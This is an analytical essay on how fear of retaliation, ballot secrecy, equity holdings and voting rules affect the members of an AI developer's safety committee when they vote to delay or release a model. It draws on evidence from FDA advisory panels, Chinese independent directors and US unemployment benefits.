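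If her vote had only a 5% chance of deciding the outcome, she would vote for delay even if she were certain that the model was safe. A needless delay would cost her the equivalent of $5 million, but her vote would have only a 5% chance of causing one, so she would expect to lose $0.25 million and gain $0.3 million. Her colleagues might reason the same way, and together they could delay a model that none of them considered dangerous.

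Role protection removes this incentive, so her threshold returns to 20%. It also protects a member whose vote for release annoys colleagues who wanted a delay, which could matter if a company's safety staff were influential.

### Open, secret and sealed votes

A company cannot punish a member for her vote if it does not know how she voted. If a secret ballot reduced the chance of retaliation from 20% to 5%, her threshold at π = 5% would fall from 68% to 32%. With an open vote and a one-sixth recovery, it would be 60%.

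Voting order also matters. If members vote aloud and in turn, the last member knows whether her vote will decide the outcome. If the first six have split evenly, it will, and her threshold is only 22.4%. If four colleagues have already voted for release, a vote for delay can't change the result but could still expose her to retaliation. Earlier speakers can also sway her opinion, especially if they are senior.

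The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a similar worry about the outside experts who advise it on new drugs. These experts used to vote in turn. Since 2007 they have generally voted simultaneously, and then the agency announces each expert's vote and the experts explain their reasons. The economists Melissa Newham and Rune Midjord compared votes under the two procedures and found signs that experts voting in turn had sometimes followed those who voted before them. The agency considered different drugs in the two periods, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment would be.

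AI developers could easily adopt the simultaneous voting used by FDA advisory committees. But the evidence from those committees is about conformity among members, not fear of retaliation, because a drug company cannot dismiss the experts who judge its product.

Votes are harder to keep secret on a small committee. If a committee of seven announces a vote of six to one and only one member argued for delay, everyone who heard the discussion will know who dissented. The committee could announce only the decision, but managers who attend the discussion would still hear her arguments. She might keep quiet to protect herself, and her colleagues would vote without learning what she had noticed in the test results. Her silence could do more harm than an open vote, because one good argument may change several votes.

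Dal Bó also examined when votes should be secret. Secrecy stops an outsider from rewarding decisive votes, so the outsider must instead offer members a reward that depends on the committee's decision. Open voting lets the people a member represents hold her to account, as voters do with a legislator. He concluded that votes should be secret unless pressure from those people is strong and they are well informed. At an AI developer, an open vote would be seen mostly by managers and colleagues who want the release, and not by the public whom the committee protects. That favours keeping votes secret from management.

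Members may also vote to impress people who judge their competence. *Decision Making in Committees* (Levy, 2007) models experts who care about their reputations. When outsiders see only the committee's decision, the experts tend to follow whatever bias the committee's rules already contain. For instance, if a reform needs more than a simple majority, members vote against it more often than they would if their votes were public. On an AI developer's seven-member committee, a secret ballot could therefore be a mistake if delay needed five votes, because members might lean even further towards release. If release needed five votes, they might lean towards delay.

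Levy also found that secrecy can produce better decisions than openness if the committee has the right voting rule. Her theory applies best to members who want to look competent and is less useful if their managers reward obedience.

Voting in public may also lead experts to hide their real views and follow popular opinion, a concern Levy notes in *Decision–making procedures for committees of careerist experts*. Something similar seems to have happened at the US Federal Reserve. In 1993 members of its interest-rate committee learned that the public would eventually be able to read transcripts of their meetings. The economist Ellen Meade and the political scientist David Stasavage found that members afterwards voiced less disagreement with the chairman's proposals. A detailed record of an AI developer's committee meetings could have the same effect if managers can read it.

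A sealed record of the votes, held outside management, seems the best compromise.

| Method | Who knows how she voted | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open vote | Colleagues and managers | She can easily prove that managers knew | Managers can punish or reward her |
| Secret ballot | Nobody | Managers can only guess | She cannot prove her vote if they guess correctly |
| Sealed record | An outside record-keeper | She can prove her vote later | Managers may still learn her views from the discussion |

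To protect the discussion too, each member could write down her estimate of the danger and her reasons before the meeting, and the record-keeper could circulate these notes without names. Colleagues would sometimes recognise who wrote a note, but a member with an unpopular view would know whether anyone shared it before she had to defend it aloud.

### What happened to Chinese directors who dissented

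Researchers can rarely see how individual board members vote. China is an exception because listed companies there have had to disclose since 2004 when an independent director votes against a proposal or abstains. Like members of a safety committee, these directors are supposed to check managers who can influence whether they keep their seats.

Jiang, Wan and Zhao, in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, collected all 859 proposals from 2004 to 2012 on which at least one independent director dissented. In 597 cases only one did, and 92% of the proposals passed. Most dissenters therefore resembled a committee member whose vote is unlikely to decide the outcome. Directors dissented at only about 0.6% of board meetings. Khanna and Ma (2013), in *Independent Directors’ Dissent on Boards*, suspect that the disclosure rule helps keep dissent rare, because companies work harder to settle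 disagreements that they would otherwise have to publish.

Companies reappointed 44.6% of the dissenters and 55.6% of the other directors. The difference does not prove that the companies punished dissent, because some dissenters may have been glad to leave a badly run company.

A second comparison gives better evidence that directors respond to the risk. Independent directors in China could serve at most two three-year terms at the same company, so only first-term directors could be denied reappointment. Jiang and colleagues compared directors who voted on the same proposal, which rules out differences between companies or proposals. First-term directors were about five percentage points less likely to dissent than second-term directors, and the average dissent rate was 34%. Industry experience did not explain the difference. This supports giving safety committee members a single term that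 the company cannot renew.

The journal version of *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* also reports that directors were more likely to dissent in the 60 days before the chair who had appointed them left the board, and after the chair had left. Their legal rights did not change, so either gratitude to the chair or fear of the chair must have held some of them back earlier.

The evidence on dissenters' later careers conflicts. Jiang and colleagues looked at votes and found that dissenters went on to gain more seats at other companies and were less likely to face penalties from regulators. *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?* (Du, Hou and colleagues, 2018) looked at the formal opinions that independent directors must publish on important decisions. It found that directors who publicly said no often left the company's board and tended to lose seats elsewhere. Yet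 share prices rose at other companies where these directors served, which suggests that investors valued their vigilance even if the people choosing directors did not.

These findings probably understate how much fear would affect an employee of an AI developer. Independent directors in the sample earned an average of about $6,840 a year from their companies, and more than a third were academics with careers elsewhere. The member in the test case stands to lose $3 million and her main job. She also cannot build a public reputation for independence, because outsiders will not learn how she voted. However, she knows the technology better than most outside directors know their companies' accounts, and may be surer of her judgement.

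Ma and Khanna found that Chinese directors who dissented tended to give mild, subjective reasons and rarely criticised management openly. A member of an AI safety committee might do the same, for example by writing that she would feel more comfortable with another month of testing. She may not have reported any specific danger, so a disclosure law such as California's SB 53 might not protect her.

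### Do people speak up more when losing a job costs less?

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in American unemployment benefits, which make dismissal less costly to an employee. After benefits rose, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. Inspectors also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so the extra complaints were not all frivolous. The rise in complaints was concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations, which suggests that higher benefits encouraged complaints by making employees less afraid of retaliation.

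In the model, higher unemployment benefits work like a larger r, because the employee gets back more of what she loses. The study is therefore good evidence that compensation can encourage people to speak up even if it does nothing to prevent retaliation. But benefits arrive within weeks, whereas damages may take years, so a dollar of damages might encourage her less than a dollar of benefits.

The effect is unlikely to be the same size at AI developers. California has long capped unemployment benefits at $450 a week, or about $12,000 over the usual 26 weeks. That could cover rent for a warehouse worker who reports a broken guardrail, but it is 0.4% of what the member in the test case loses. An employee can also complain to a safety regulator confidentially, while a committee member often has to object in front of her colleagues.

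Researchers could test this better if several developers introduced protection at different times. They could ask members to record their private estimates of danger before each vote, then see whether protection made members more willing to vote for delay at the same estimated level of danger. Counting votes for delay would not be enough, because later models might be more dangerous.

### Would protection make committees too cautious?

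Companies could reasonably fear that protected members will vote for delay too often. A member who approves a model that later helps someone make a weapon may regret it for the rest of her life. If she delays a safe model, she may never learn that the delay was needless, and most of the harm falls on other people, including investors, employees, and patients who could have benefited from medical research done with the model.

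The member's own D of $5 million may therefore be too low. If the true cost of a needless delay were $20 million, she should vote for delay only when she thinks the chance of danger is at least 50%, but without retaliation she would do so at 20%. Fear of losing her job would offset some of this bias, but it is a poor remedy because it also deters members who have weighed the costs correctly from voting for delay. It deters them most when they expect to be outvoted, regardless of how dangerous the model is. Managers could instead give the committee an estimate of what each week of delay would cost users as well as the company.

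Her H may also be wrong. She may undervalue the harm because most of the people a dangerous model would hurt have no say on the committee. Or she may overestimate what a delay can achieve if a rival is about to release a similar model with weaker safeguards. Protection cannot correct these errors, but it lets members argue about them honestly.

Majority voting limits the damage that one overcautious member can do. Suppose unprotected members of a seven-person committee each have a 40% chance of voting to delay a dangerous model and a 10% chance of voting to delay a safe one, and protection raises these figures to 60% and 20%. If they vote independently, the committee will delay 71% of dangerous models instead of 29%, and 3.3% of safe models instead of 0.3%. If ten models in every hundred are dangerous, protection makes the committee delay about four more dangerous models and about three more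 safe ones. Protection is clearly worthwhile if each dangerous model that isn't delayed causes $20 million in harm and each needless delay costs $5 million.

The calculation is optimistic because members do not vote independently. They read the same test results and talk to each other, so a misleading test could frighten all seven. A committee could limit the harm from mistaken delays by making each one expire after a few weeks unless a majority votes to extend it and names the evidence it is waiting for.

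Giving each member a veto would be riskier than requiring a majority vote. A Swedish safety representative can stop dangerous work on her own, but a committee member with the same power could impose excessive caution on everyone. A majority rule lets lawmakers protect members strongly without relying on each of them to have good judgement.

Punishing members for missing a danger would be a worse mistake than protecting them too well. Yang's *The Economics of Independent Director Exit and Voice* describes how a Chinese law that greatly increased fines for directors who fail to detect false accounts led more directors to resign. Resignations rose particularly at the companies most likely to have false accounts and among directors with more reputation to lose. Members of an AI developer's safety committee facing similar penalties might leave when the company most needed them, or vote to delay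 everything.

### What protection would leave unchanged

Loyalty could keep a member from voting for delay even if she did not fear dismissal. Schuett and colleagues list conflict between personal values and loyalty, separately from fear, among the reasons insiders do not report misconduct. In China, independent directors were less likely to dissent if they had studied with the company's chairman, chief executive or owner, come from the same place, or worked for the same employer. Members of an AI developer's committee all work for the same company as the people whose work they review, and many will have friends on the team that built the model. Those friendships can also be useful, because an engineer may tell a friend about a worry that she would never put in a report.

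Equity gives members a reason to approve a release however well the law protects their jobs. The member in the test case holds $2.5 million in shares. If a launch would raise their value by 10%, or $0.25 million, and a delay would lose that gain, her threshold rises from 20% to 21%. A senior researcher with $25 million in shares would gain $2.5 million from the same rise, and her threshold would be 30%, about the same as for a member who fears retaliation and has a 25% chance of casting the deciding vote. The true effect may be smaller, because a delay usually only postpones the gain and a disaster could wipe it out. A secret ballot does not remove this incentive, because a member's shares rise in value after a launch however she voted. The company could reduce the conflict of interest by letting members exchange their shares for a diversified investment when they join the committee.

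The choice of members could matter more than either. Among the Chinese directors, lawyers were the most likely to dissent and the heads of other companies the least, even when voting on the same proposal. An AI developer could choose sincere optimists, who would put the danger at 10% where others put it at 30%, or people who worry less about the harm. A member who valued averting the harm at $5 million instead of $20 million would vote for delay only if she put the danger above 50%, even if she had no fear of retaliation. Four such members would be a majority on a committee of seven, so the company would have no reason to retaliate against the other three.
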